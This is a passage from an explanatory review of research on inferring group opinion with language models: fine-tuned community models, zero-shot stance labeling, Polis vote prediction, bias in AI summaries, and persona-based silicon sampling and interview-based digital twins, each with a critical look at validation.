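| COVID-19 posts | 0.012 | −0.013 | 0.025 | −0.105 |
| WallStreetBets | −0.059 | −0.066 | 0.007 | −0.123 |

Wald and Pfahler describe the NoNewNormal model as clearly biased in favor of Christianity, but its preference for Christians over Muslims is almost exactly the same as that of GPT-Neo, the model it was fine-tuned from. Their finding that the model is unusually negative about Jewish people is better supported, because fine-tuning widened the gap between Christians and Jews from 0.064 to 0.147.

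The subtraction assumes that the original bias survives fine-tuning intact and that the community's bias is added to it. If fine-tuning had erased everything GPT-Neo had learned about religion, the full 0.236 would come from the Christian forum. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. In four of the six models the gap shrank by about 0.1, so training on forum posts of almost any kind may weaken GPT-Neo's original preference. The gap in the Christian forum's model is 0.188 larger than the average for the other five community models, which is 0.048. A model fine-tuned on random forum posts would have been a better baseline than the original GPT-Neo, much as random Chinese web pages were in the experiment on state media.

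Some of the reported differences are too small to interpret. Wald and Pfahler say that NoNewNormal produced the only model with an anti-Asian bias, but its average was −0.007 for Asian people, 0.000 for white people and −0.067 for Black people. They trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much these numbers would change in a second run.

The model trained on the Muslim forum wrote slightly more positively about Christians than about Muslims. This doesn't necessarily mean that the members prefer Christians, since they may write more about the hardships of other Muslims.

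Most importantly, no survey of the six communities exists to check these findings against. Models trained on different forums write differently about the same groups, and Wald and Pfahler reasonably attribute this to the posts, since nothing else differed between the models. But we don't know whether the members of ChristianChat dislike Muslims, or how many of them do. Wald and Pfahler recommend the method as a starting point for studying a community.

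### What people read instead of what they write

Chu and colleagues trained their models on the news that a group follows. This avoids the problem that most people post little, but it works only if what people read is linked to what they think. For each of CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* and National Public Radio, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on coronavirus articles from the week before a Pew survey, about 384 on average. They then compared the model's fill-in-the-blank scores with the survey answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source.

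The correlation between the scores and the survey answers was 0.458. BERT without fine-tuning reached 0.274, even though its training data, books and Wikipedia, included no articles about COVID-19. Chu and colleagues think it had learned about precautions from articles on earlier epidemics. A much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous two, reached only 0.237 after training on the same news.

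Fine-tuning therefore seems to help, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.350 to 0.553 with fine-tuning and 0.151 to 0.388 without, overlap slightly. Some of the improvement could come from the scoring, because only the fine-tuned models' scores are ratios to the original probabilities.

The predictions also worked better for audiences in which more people said they followed coronavirus news very closely, even after accounting for age, education, race and sex. This fits the idea that the news matters, but people also choose outlets they already agree with, and Chu and colleagues stress that they did not measure causation. Someone who only wants to estimate an audience's opinion does not need to know whether Fox News persuaded its viewers or attracted people who already agreed with it.

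The second test, on consumer confidence, went worse. Across 22 questions asked monthly for two years, the correlation was only 0.104. It was 0.376 for questions about how the economy as a whole had changed, and negative for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. This makes sense, because newspapers don't report on individual readers' finances. The method therefore can't be expected to work for opinions that people form from their own lives.

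Chu and colleagues could also trace a model's answer back to similar sentences in the news. The Fox model favored the view that the virus was a minor threat more than the CNN model did, and more of the closest sentences in Fox's articles than in CNN's played down the danger. The researchers did not show that these sentences caused the answers, but a reader can use them to judge whether an answer is plausible.

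Guo, Ma and Vosoughi (2022), in *Measuring Media Bias via Masked Language Modeling*, studied the news itself by fine-tuning models on articles from different outlets and measuring how the outlets' coverage of five polarized topics differs. According to Wald and Pfahler's summary, the researchers used one BERT model for each of ten American outlets. They took two-word phrases that all ten outlets had used, blanked out a neighboring word and recorded each model's ten most probable words for the blank. The more two models' predictions differed, the greater the measured distance between their outlets. Nobody had to label articles as left or right, but without such labels the distances show only that two outlets write differently about a topic, not which of them is slanted.

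Guo and colleagues report high reliability, and models trained on one topic worked nearly as well on others. But a language model may not be necessary to study a community's views from its words. D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022) mapped the biases of about a hundred newspapers from roughly a million articles, based only on how often particular phrases appeared in each paper.

### Following a community from week to week

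In the most careful successor to these studies, *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024), Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues followed 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020. They selected equal numbers of men and women and dropped organizations and unusually active or inactive accounts. For each of 35 weeks, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on about 385,000 tweets. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, which took about 20 minutes per week of tweets.

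They then gave each week's model a question from a weekly YouGov poll, which asked some 2,000 British adults which of 12 moods they had felt. The models' probability for "scared" peaked in the week of the first lockdown, as fear did in the survey. The correlations over time were strong for "scared", "happy", "sad", "frustrated", "bored" and "energetic", and weak for several other moods. The correlation for "optimistic" was strongly negative, so the models' estimate tended to rise when optimism in the survey fell.

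The tweets themselves probably caused that reversal. The researchers also ran a conventional classifier that labels the emotion in each tweet, and its results for optimism were reversed too. Both methods also showed a second peak of fear around June 1, when the government was lifting restrictions, but the survey did not. People may express optimism on Twitter for different reasons than they report it to a pollster, or worried people may have been tweeting more, and improving the model would not fix either problem.

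On the four moods that both methods could measure, the classifier did slightly better, but it only recognizes emotions for which someone has labeled thousands of examples. A community model can be asked anything, and Ahnert and colleagues also asked theirs about the health service, the government and Boris Johnson, the prime minister. For two of these, YouGov's monthly surveys gave them only nine points to compare. A correlation over time can also show that fear rose in March 2020, but not how many people were afraid.

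Longer training made the models better at predicting the tweets but worse at matching the survey. Anyone without a survey to check against would therefore train too much, because better prediction is the usual sign that training is going well.

### Recovering opinions that researchers planted

Surveys are imperfect checks, so some researchers plant an opinion in the training text and see whether the model reproduces it. Ahnert and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of tweets that people had labeled happy or sad. As the share of happy tweets rose from 0 to 100 percent, the probability of the answer "happy" rose almost linearly. But results varied considerably between training runs, so a single run would have been unreliable.

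Susaiyah, Pandya and Härmä (2023), in *Opinion Mining Using Population-Tuned Generative Language Models*, took about 300,000 restaurant reviews and replaced the names of foods with the names of companies in positive reviews and American cities in negative ones. This produced sentences such as "The Altoona was dry." By changing how consistently they made these replacements, they could plant an opinion of any strength. They also kept 20 percent of the company and city names out of the training text.

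For names in the training text, the models reproduced the planted opinions in roughly the right proportions. The strength of the planted opinion correlated with the sentiment of the generated text at 0.91 to 0.99 for companies and −0.76 to −0.91 for cities, where the correlation should be negative. For companies that were not in the training text, the correlation was still 0.79 to 0.89. For unseen cities it was 0.49 to 0.72, which is the wrong direction, so the more negative the reviews of cities were overall, the more positively the models tended to write about a new one.

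Susaiyah and colleagues suggest that the reviews contained an uneven mix of companies and cities and that the original models knew little about many of the cities. Whatever the cause, the result is worrying, because the main reason to train a model instead of searching the posts is to learn about things the posts do not mention directly. In this experiment, that worked for one category and failed for the other, and nobody could have told which was which without knowing the planted opinion.

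### People who can no longer answer

Researchers can survey a living community instead of training a model on its words, but they can't survey people from the past, and systematic opinion polls go back only to the 1930s. *Chronologic* (2026) quotes behavioral scientists who hope that models can reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings they were trained on.

The obvious approach is to fine-tune a modern model on old books, as Susaiyah and colleagues did with GPT-2 on the works of Plato, the Bible and the Bhagavad Gita. The Plato model produced more positive text about children than the original model did. But fine-tuning on a few old books will remove little of what a modern model has learned about later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on books from 1880 to 1914. An automated judge mistook their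 imitations of the period's prose for authentic text, but human readers could still tell the difference. Fittschen, Li and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, likewise found that models trained from scratch on historical text kept periods apart better than a fine-tuned modern model did.

Several groups have since trained larger models on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. TypewriterLM, the subject of *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026), has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1913. Its developers had to guard against later text slipping in, such as a modern introduction scanned with a Victorian novel. They also had to turn the model into a usable assistant without teaching it the modern words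 and ideas that it would pick up from ordinary post-training.

These models avoid hindsight, but it is still unclear whose views they contain. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only talkie's cut-off date. The model also learned from much earlier text, so its answer about women's suffrage could owe as much to text from 1880 as to text from 1930. The people who wrote for publication were never a cross-section of the public, archives kept only part of what they wrote, and scanning errors distort the record further. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) concludes that such a model extends what people wrote and preserved and does not represent what people in 1930 believed.

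*Chronologic* tests a more modest use. Its questions ask for the reply of a particular kind of writer, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and the test checks whether the answer is accurate and fits that writer's perspective and the style of the period. Historians can look up the answers to these questions, but if a student asks what "Victorians thought" about poverty, there is currently no easy way to tell an accurate reply from a caricature. Researchers could check historical word embeddings against census data, but no census recorded attitudes toward the poor.

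### Compared with reading the posts

A researcher who has the posts could read a sample of them or classify them all with software. Wald and Pfahler give two reasons to train a model instead. The researcher can ask about any group or topic without first finding the posts about it, and the model may have learned associations from passages that never name the group. The Indian study supports both points. Its comments contained "vote for" 26,301 times but "cast your vote to" only 22 times, so a search for the rarer phrase would have found almost nothing, while the model could still complete it.

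The argument from convenience was stronger when classifying posts meant paying people to label thousands of examples. As EBanks and Jain note, large language models can now classify the stance of a text with few or no labeled examples. A researcher can use one to check every post on the cycling forum and mark those that favor a car ban, including those that never use the word "ban". She then has real posts with authors and dates, and can count members instead of messages, reread the doubtful cases and report how many people said nothing. A generated post has no author and may express a view that no member ever agreed with.

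A community model will answer questions about topics the community has never discussed. If nobody on the cycling forum has mentioned import tariffs, a search correctly finds nothing, but the model will still write 50 replies about tariffs if asked. Those replies will mostly reflect its original training. Researchers can check for this by running the same prompt on the original model. If the two models give similar answers, the forum has probably contributed little.

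Members who post a lot distort both methods, but they are easier to correct for when classifying real posts, because a researcher can give each author equal weight. Before training a model, she has to limit the number of posts per author, as Palakodety and colleagues did, which discards most of what the active members wrote. Bots and coordinated accounts are harder to correct for, since each account looks like a separate person. Someone reading the posts may notice 300 nearly identical messages from new accounts, but a model trained on them only becomes more likely to produce the opinion they repeat, and its output doesn't show why.

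Training a separate model for each community may not be necessary. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested whether current models could reproduce the attitudes and tone of reactions in 207 Reddit communities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the differences between communities much better when the prompt described the community. This takes far less computing than fine-tuning 207 models, but it relies on what the model has already learned about a community, so it would help little with a small or new forum.

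When a researcher has a community's posts, a trained model is more useful for finding questions than for answering them. If the model of the cycling forum produces unexpectedly hostile text about electric scooters, she can search the posts for mentions of scooters and see who wrote what. If she finds no such hostility there, she should not report it as the members' opinion.

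## Finding opinion and bias within a single discussion

A general model can label the posts on the cycling forum, summarize the discussion, or predict how members would vote on proposals they never commented on. The model's own biases can distort all of these results.

### Labeling each comment

Stance detection means deciding whether a text is for or against something. In a typical prompt, the researcher explains the task, names the target, such as "banning cars from the city center", includes one comment, and asks for a single word, "favor" or "against". The researcher repeats this for every comment and counts the labels. Political slant can be measured in much the same way. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), 22 models rated each argument from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or marked it as not political.

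Researchers usually measure accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For the label "favor", *P* is the share of comments with that label that really are in favor, and *R* is the share of comments in favor that get the label. If a model labels 50 comments "favor" and is right about 40 of them, *P* is 0.8. If 80 comments were really in favor, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62 out of a possible 1.

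In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues tested five models on stance detection, using three collections of tweets and debate posts. GPT-3.5 scored between 0.69 and 0.79, while the weakest model, Falcon, scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would score on evenly divided posts. All five models are now old, so current ones probably do better.

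Even a very accurate model can give a poor estimate of opinion. Suppose 600 of 1,000 posts support the car ban. One model mislabels a tenth of the posts on each side, so it is 90 percent accurate and counts 580 supporters. Another labels every supporter correctly but mistakes 80 of the 400 opponents for supporters, so it is 92 percent accurate and counts 680. The second model's estimate is worse because all its errors add supporters, while most of the first model's errors cancel out.

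Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science research with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Judged against the conclusions from human labels, the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and small models' labels about half the time. Most of the wrong conclusions missed a real difference.

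Prompt wording explained very little of this risk. But a dishonest researcher could try several models and wordings and report whichever gave the desired answer. With the models and prompts in the study, this would have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed.

### Writing comments to train a smaller model

A discussion platform may prefer a small model that does nothing but detect stance, because it is cheap and gives consistent answers. Such a model needs labeled examples, though, and a new topic has none. Wagner, Ziegele and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection*, had a language model write them:

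1. They fine-tuned BERT on a large collection of comments by Swiss election candidates, in German, with labels for stance.
2. They chose ten questions that were not in BERT's training data. For each one, the model Mistral-7B wrote up to 1,000 comments, half as a person in favor and half as a person against. It wrote in English, and software translated the comments into German.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on the synthetic comments for each question and tested it on real ones.

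| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B labels the real comments itself | 0.419 |
| BERT trained only on other questions | 0.693 |
| The same, plus 1,000 synthetic comments on the wrong question | 0.694 |
| The same, plus 1,000 synthetic comments on the right question | 0.723 |
| The same, plus some real comments labeled by people | 0.754 |

The synthetic comments helped only when they were about the right question, so BERT must have learned something about the topic and not just the style of an argument. The gain of 0.03 is modest, and adding human labels for some of the real comments produced a further gain of about the same size. BERT trained on the synthetic comments and human labels for only a quarter of the real ones did better than BERT trained on all the human labels alone.

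Wagner and colleagues decided which comments people should label by comparing each real comment with the most similar synthetic ones. If about half of those were in favor and half against, the real comment was probably ambiguous and worth labeling. With 1,000 synthetic comments, however, choosing real comments at random worked better than this method.

Mistral-7B labeled the comments poorly, partly because it sometimes refused or gave rambling answers. A current model would probably label them much better, which weakens the case for training BERT, except to save money.

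The synthetic comments were also less emotional than the real ones and typically had more than 100 words, while most real comments had fewer than 40. A detector trained on synthetic comments may therefore have trouble with short, sarcastic replies. Because half the synthetic comments are in favor by design, only the real comments can provide information about how many people support a proposal.

### Predicting votes that people did not cast

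On Polis, an online platform for public consultations, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Nobody can vote on every statement. In a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about 2,000 residents cast about 226,000 votes on 896 statements, roughly one in eight of the possible votes. The platform has to fill in the missing votes before it can sort participants into opinion groups.

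In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) gave a base model a participant's earlier votes and asked it whether that person would agree with another statement. The model's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave agreement a probability of 80 percent, participants agreed about 80 percent of the time. In most cases it was at least 90 percent confident.

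A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If participants agree with 70 percent of all statements, a model that always answers "70 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which statements a particular person will agree with. The high confidence of Small and colleagues' model shows that it did more than this, but they don't report a comparison with a simpler method. Good calibration overall can also hide errors about particular groups. Small and colleagues warn that the model may systematically misrepresent people whose views don't fit the usual ideological patterns.

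For *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 US residents to explain their views on abortion and to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each of five statements captured those views. They gave GPT-4o a participant's explanations and four of the ratings, and it predicted the fifth with an average error of 0.93 points. Given two unequal ratings, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was still 83.3 percent when the two ratings were of the same statement from different participants, so the model was not relying only on which statements were popular.

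Fish and colleagues used these predictions to summarize the whole group in five new statements. The model wrote candidate statements, and the program kept the one that at least 20 people were predicted to like most. It then set aside the 20 best-matched people and repeated the process for the rest. In a second sample of 100 people, 84 said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", though the researchers assigned the statements after seeing everyone's ratings, to make the average rating as high as possible. When GPT-4o simply read all the opinions and wrote five statements, 78 people were as satisfied, only six fewer.

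In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limited the total length of the summary instead of the number of statements. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would mislead the reader. Their rule would instead give the majority's view 90 percent of the space. On four sets of opinions, from drug reviews and a Polis consultation, the method beat four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

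But a method that predicts individual votes accurately can still misrepresent the group's opinion. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a method predicts 75 percent of the missing votes correctly but lowers a popular proposal's approval from 80 to 40 percent. The paper also compares several methods on data from 14 consultations and finds almost no relationship between a method's accuracy and how well it preserves approval rates (*R*² = 0.05).

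They also looked at each proposal's approval within political groups and recorded the error for the group whose approval was predicted least accurately. Even for the best method, this error averaged 21.7 percentage points. Some of it comes from groups with few votes, since one wrong prediction among five votes shifts a group's approval by 20 points. Still, errors this large are a concern for anyone using predicted votes to find common ground between left and right.

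Most of the methods compared learn mainly from voting patterns. Lequeu and colleagues tested direct prediction by a language model on only three small consultations because of the cost. The largest consultation in the study, with 54,000 participants and 4,400 proposals, would have required about 250 million separate predictions. A cheaper method that combines voting patterns with a language model's numerical representation of each proposal gave the best compromise between accuracy and distortion.

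### Testing whether the model's lean changes the labels

A model's own bias can affect how it interprets other people's words. One way to test for this is to change who supposedly wrote a statement and keep everything else the same.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested whether naming a party changes how language models label political statements. Four models labeled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, neutral or negative toward it. Each model labeled every statement once without a party name and once with each of four parties' names, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Adding the Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely. Adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 points more likely.

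In an earlier experiment with the same statements, the names of these two parties also affected human coders' labels, but the names of the center-left and center-right parties did not. All four names affected the models' labels. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also report that party names had a larger effect on the models than on people. That comparison is less certain because their regressions measure an effect relative to the unexplained variation in the labels, so the larger effect may only reflect less variation in the models' labels.

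Whether this is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. A vague promise of an "objective" policy probably means something different coming from the Freedom Party, and knowing the author often helps. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) cites a study of a political forum in which information about the user improved stance detection by 17.5 to 38.5 percent. But if the researcher wants to test whether the parties write differently about immigration, labels that depend on the party's name will exaggerate the difference, because they already reflect the model's assumptions about each party.

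*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes a test in six languages that swapped politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences. Every model classified the sentiment of some sentences differently depending on the name. The simplest remedy is to remove the real names, and replacing them with invented ones reduced the problem.

Other clues are harder to remove. Dubreuil and colleagues found that models tended to associate simply written posts with support for marijuana, even when the writers opposed it. They also found that models linked African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, although they describe the effects of dialect as small overall. According to *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024), a comment's emotional tone can also skew the label a model gives it.

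### What summaries leave out

A summary can be accurate about everything it mentions and still leave out a group of participants. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models for this kind of omission. In one part of the study, 1,000 Americans gave their opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The researchers scored how well each model's summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

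Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so the size of the group can't explain the result.

Few of the people who felt alone in their opinion had given unusual answers. Some had written something ordinary, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. One person who used AI to help brew kombucha gave an unusual answer but did not feel in the minority.

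The scores came from a small model trained on human ratings, and its correlation with those ratings was only about 0.48. The model may have been worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary, which would create a gap even if the summary covered them. The random control doesn't rule this out. Also, not every gap is unfair, because a short summary should give more space to an opinion that 600 people share than to one that six people share.

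Consensus statements written by language models can also fail to reflect the majority's opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested three small models and the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a whole group might accept. According to a classifier, between 56 and 63 percent of their consensus statements did not match the majority's position. This is not always a failure, since a compromise need not side with the majority, but a reader who takes such a statement for the majority's opinion will often be wrong.

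Summaries may also be too vague to correct. In Small and colleagues' test on the Bowling Green consultation, Claude wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A reader can't tell from this whether the group wanted more treatment, harsher sentences or neither.

### Checking the results with people

People who label a random sample of the comments to check the model shouldn't see the commenters' parties either, since the Austrian coders reacted to them too. The researcher might use the human labels alone. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels gave false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers added model labels without a statistical correction. But a small sample misses many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20 percent of the conclusions were wrong.

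Predicted votes are easier to check, because the researcher can hide some real votes and see whether the model predicts them correctly. She should compare predicted and real approval rates within each group, as well as measuring overall accuracy. Small and colleagues suggest publishing the real and predicted totals side by side. They also reject replacing participants with predicted votes, which they say would be "catastrophic" for deliberation.

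Participants are the best judges of whether a summary includes their views. Small and colleagues plan to show them short summaries of their group's position and collect corrections. They have not tested how well this works, and people who felt ignored the first time may not come back. A model could help by flagging the comments that a summary represents worst, but general-purpose models are unreliable judges of this. In the study of 18 models, the correlation between their ratings of summaries and people's ratings was never above 0.4.

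Fish and colleagues propose a binding check, in which participants vote on the model's statements alongside statements written by other participants. The model's summary fails if one of the human statements would better represent everyone in a large enough group. With 100 people and five statements, the group needs at least 20 people, so a minority of ten could still go unrepresented.

Another option is to choose a few of the participants' own statements, which prevents a model from rewording anyone's opinion. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) studies ways to do this, including a rule that each chosen statement should represent about the same number of people. But the choice depends on how people vote on each statement, and if most of the votes are predictions, their errors will affect which statements are chosen.

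## Simulating survey respondents with personas

To predict someone's votes on Polis, a model needs some of that person's earlier votes. Silicon sampling can work from just a short description of a person, sometimes only age, sex, race and party. The researcher assumes that a general model has learned how people who fit the description answer questions.

### From descriptions to a percentage

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a region's adults would ban cars from the center of its main city. One adult in five lives in the center, half live in the suburbs and the rest live in the countryside. She first draws 1,000 personas in these proportions, either from census tables or by copying the characteristics of people who answered an earlier survey. Copying real people keeps the combinations of characteristics realistic, whereas drawing age and marital status independently would produce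 too many 19-year-old widows.

She then writes each persona as a prompt, such as "I am 46 years old. I live in a suburb and drive to work. When a pollster asked me whether the city should ban cars from its center, I said". She can record one answer per persona or look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Suppose the probabilities come out like this:

| Group | Share of population | Average probability of "yes" | Contribution to topline |
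|---|---|---|---|
| City center | 20% | 70% | 14.0 |
| Suburbs | 50% | 45% | 22.5 |
| Countryside | 30% | 20% | 6.0 |
| All adults | 100% | | 42.5 |

The calculation is

topline = Σ *P*(group) × *P*(yes | group).

If she had drawn equal numbers from the three groups, the plain average would be 45 percent. She would then have to weight the groups by 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9 to get back to 42.5.

The population shares come from the census, so the model's probabilities are the less reliable input. If only 35 percent of people in the suburbs want the ban, true overall support is 37.5 percent, and the estimate will be five points too high however many personas she uses. Errors can also cancel out. A model that is 10 points too high for the center and 4 points too low for the suburbs still gives the correct overall figure. If everyone in a group gets the same probability and she records only the more probable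 answer, estimated support falls to 20 percent, because only residents of the center are recorded as saying yes.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) followed this procedure with GPT-5.4. They built personas of 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken the World Values Survey, and had the model answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times as each persona. Most researchers ask only a few questions per session, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Lam and colleagues found that asking all the questions in one prompt was much faster and gave results at least as close to the survey. With both methods, the average opinions were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little.

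### Algorithmic fidelity and its tests

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced and named silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that a model has learned many different patterns of opinion rather than one uniform bias, and that the right description can bring out a particular group's pattern. They call this property algorithmic fidelity. If a model has it, an unrepresentative training corpus matters much less. Even if the text comes mostly from young city dwellers, a pollster can include the right number of older and rural personas, as long as the model answers correctly for each one.

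They proposed four criteria for judging whether a model has this property:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- People can work out the persona's main characteristics from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- The relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior match those in human data.

The first test used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3, a base model, wrote the same kind of lists for 2,107 personas. As a young, upper-class conservative, for example, it described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Hired raters then guessed whether a person had written each list. They thought a person had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's.

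That meets the first criterion, but a caricature might too. Raters judge a list by their own idea of how a Republican talks, so a model can meet the first two criteria by writing what raters expect. The fourth criterion is the most demanding because it requires a comparison with what real people think and do.

In the best-known test, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to predict the votes of personas built from respondents to the American National Election Studies in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each persona had up to ten characteristics, including race, party, ideology, churchgoing, home state and feelings on seeing the American flag. The prompt ended with words such as "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates' names. It gave Donald Trump 96 percent for a 29-year-old white man from Louisiana who was a strong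 Republican, and 10 percent for a 58-year-old Black man from New York who was a strong Democrat.

With the more probable candidate counted as the persona's vote, GPT-3 agreed with the real respondent 85 percent of the time in 2012, 87 percent in 2016 and 89 percent in 2020. Its estimates of the Republican's overall share, which average the probabilities, were less impressive. They were 39.1, 43.2 and 47.2 percent, compared with 40.4, 47.7 and 41.2 percent among the respondents. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so only 2020 was an out-of-sample test, and that year had the largest error, six points.

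### How much party alone explains

Most Americans vote for the party they identify with, and the personas stated that party. *Example of a Contingency Table*, from the social science data archive ICPSR, shows how people of each party identification voted in 2016. ICPSR drew its teaching dataset on that election from the same American National Election Studies (ICPSR, 2025).

These counts are enough to test a very simple rule: everyone who identifies with or leans toward a party votes for its candidate, and a coin flip decides for the remaining independents. Leaving out votes for minor candidates, the rule compares with GPT-3 as follows:

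| Respondents in 2016 | GPT-3 with full persona | Party alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% |
| Independents who lean toward a party | 87% | 91% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 82% |
| Other independents | 62% | 50% |
| All | 87% | 89% |

The respondents in the two columns may not be exactly the same, so the overall two-point difference means little. But the nine further characteristics evidently gave GPT-3 no overall advantage. The simple rule also puts Trump's share at 46.5 percent, within a point of the 47.3 percent in the table, whereas GPT-3's estimate was 4.5 points too low. GPT-3 did better than the rule only for independents with no party leaning, and in 2020 its agreement with them fell to 53 percent, close to chance.

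Argyle and colleagues also removed characteristics from the prompt one or two at a time. Party helped GPT-3's accuracy more than ideology did, but no single characteristic accounted for all of it, so the model combined several clues. This finding is of little use to pollsters who already know people's parties, though it is interesting to those who study language models. The census also doesn't record party identification, so pollsters need a survey of real people to learn how many Democrats and Republicans there are.

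Another of their experiments relied on more than party. They gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to 11 questions and had it supply the twelfth, then repeated this for each question. They measured the relationship between each pair of answers with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly associated. For party and vote, V was 0.47 among people and 0.37 in the simulation. Most of the other relationships were also similar.

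The percentages were less accurate. When the prompt included "someone else" as a third choice, about half of the synthetic voters chose it, compared with a tenth of the real ones. The researchers could not have seen this in the earlier test because they had counted only the probabilities of the two main candidates. A model can thus reproduce how opinions go together but be far off on how many people hold them.

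### Views people hold and views others give them

Given a description of a person, a language model produces the kind of text that tends to follow such descriptions in its training data. Silicon sampling assumes that this text reflects the views of the people described, but other people wrote some of the text the model learned from.

Take 100 passages in which the narrator is a landlord. Landlords wrote 40 of them, and 70 percent of these oppose rent control. Novelists, comedians and angry tenants wrote the other 60, and 95 percent of their invented landlords oppose it. If the model can't tell the two kinds of passage apart, it learns

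0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 95% = 85%.

A synthetic poll of landlords would then overstate their opposition by 15 points. Nobody knows the real proportions for any group, but they presumably differ a lot between groups such as software engineers, who write about themselves constantly, and prisoners, who mostly can't.

Votes are a poor test of this assumption because the stereotype of how a group votes is accurate. Even a Democrat making fun of Republicans would portray them as voting Republican. A better test is a question on which a group's views differ from its reputation, such as Republicans' opinion of Anthony Fauci in April 2020, which was fairly warm. Durmus and colleagues' assistant failed a test of this kind when it answered as a Russian and expressed much stricter views on premarital sex than Russians hold.

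The assumption also requires the description to include whatever shapes the opinion. Two suburban men of 46 may disagree about cars because one has a child with asthma. Even a perfect model, given only their age, sex and address, could only assign both men the same odds of holding each opinion. Several research teams have therefore given models much more information about each person.

### Twins built from interviews

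In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It asked about their childhood, family, work and opinions, and made up follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, along with a personality test and several other tasks. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. To create each person's digital twin, the researchers put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and told a model to imitate that person.

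A twin chose the same answer as its human counterpart on 68.85 percent of the survey questions, while people repeated their own earlier answers on 81.25 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted result that the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

Dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable, since a twin shouldn't be penalized for missing an answer that the person changes within two weeks. But the ratio also makes weak methods look good. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology scored 71 percent on this measure.

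In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, and compared the twins with the simplest possible guess:

| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
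| Person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

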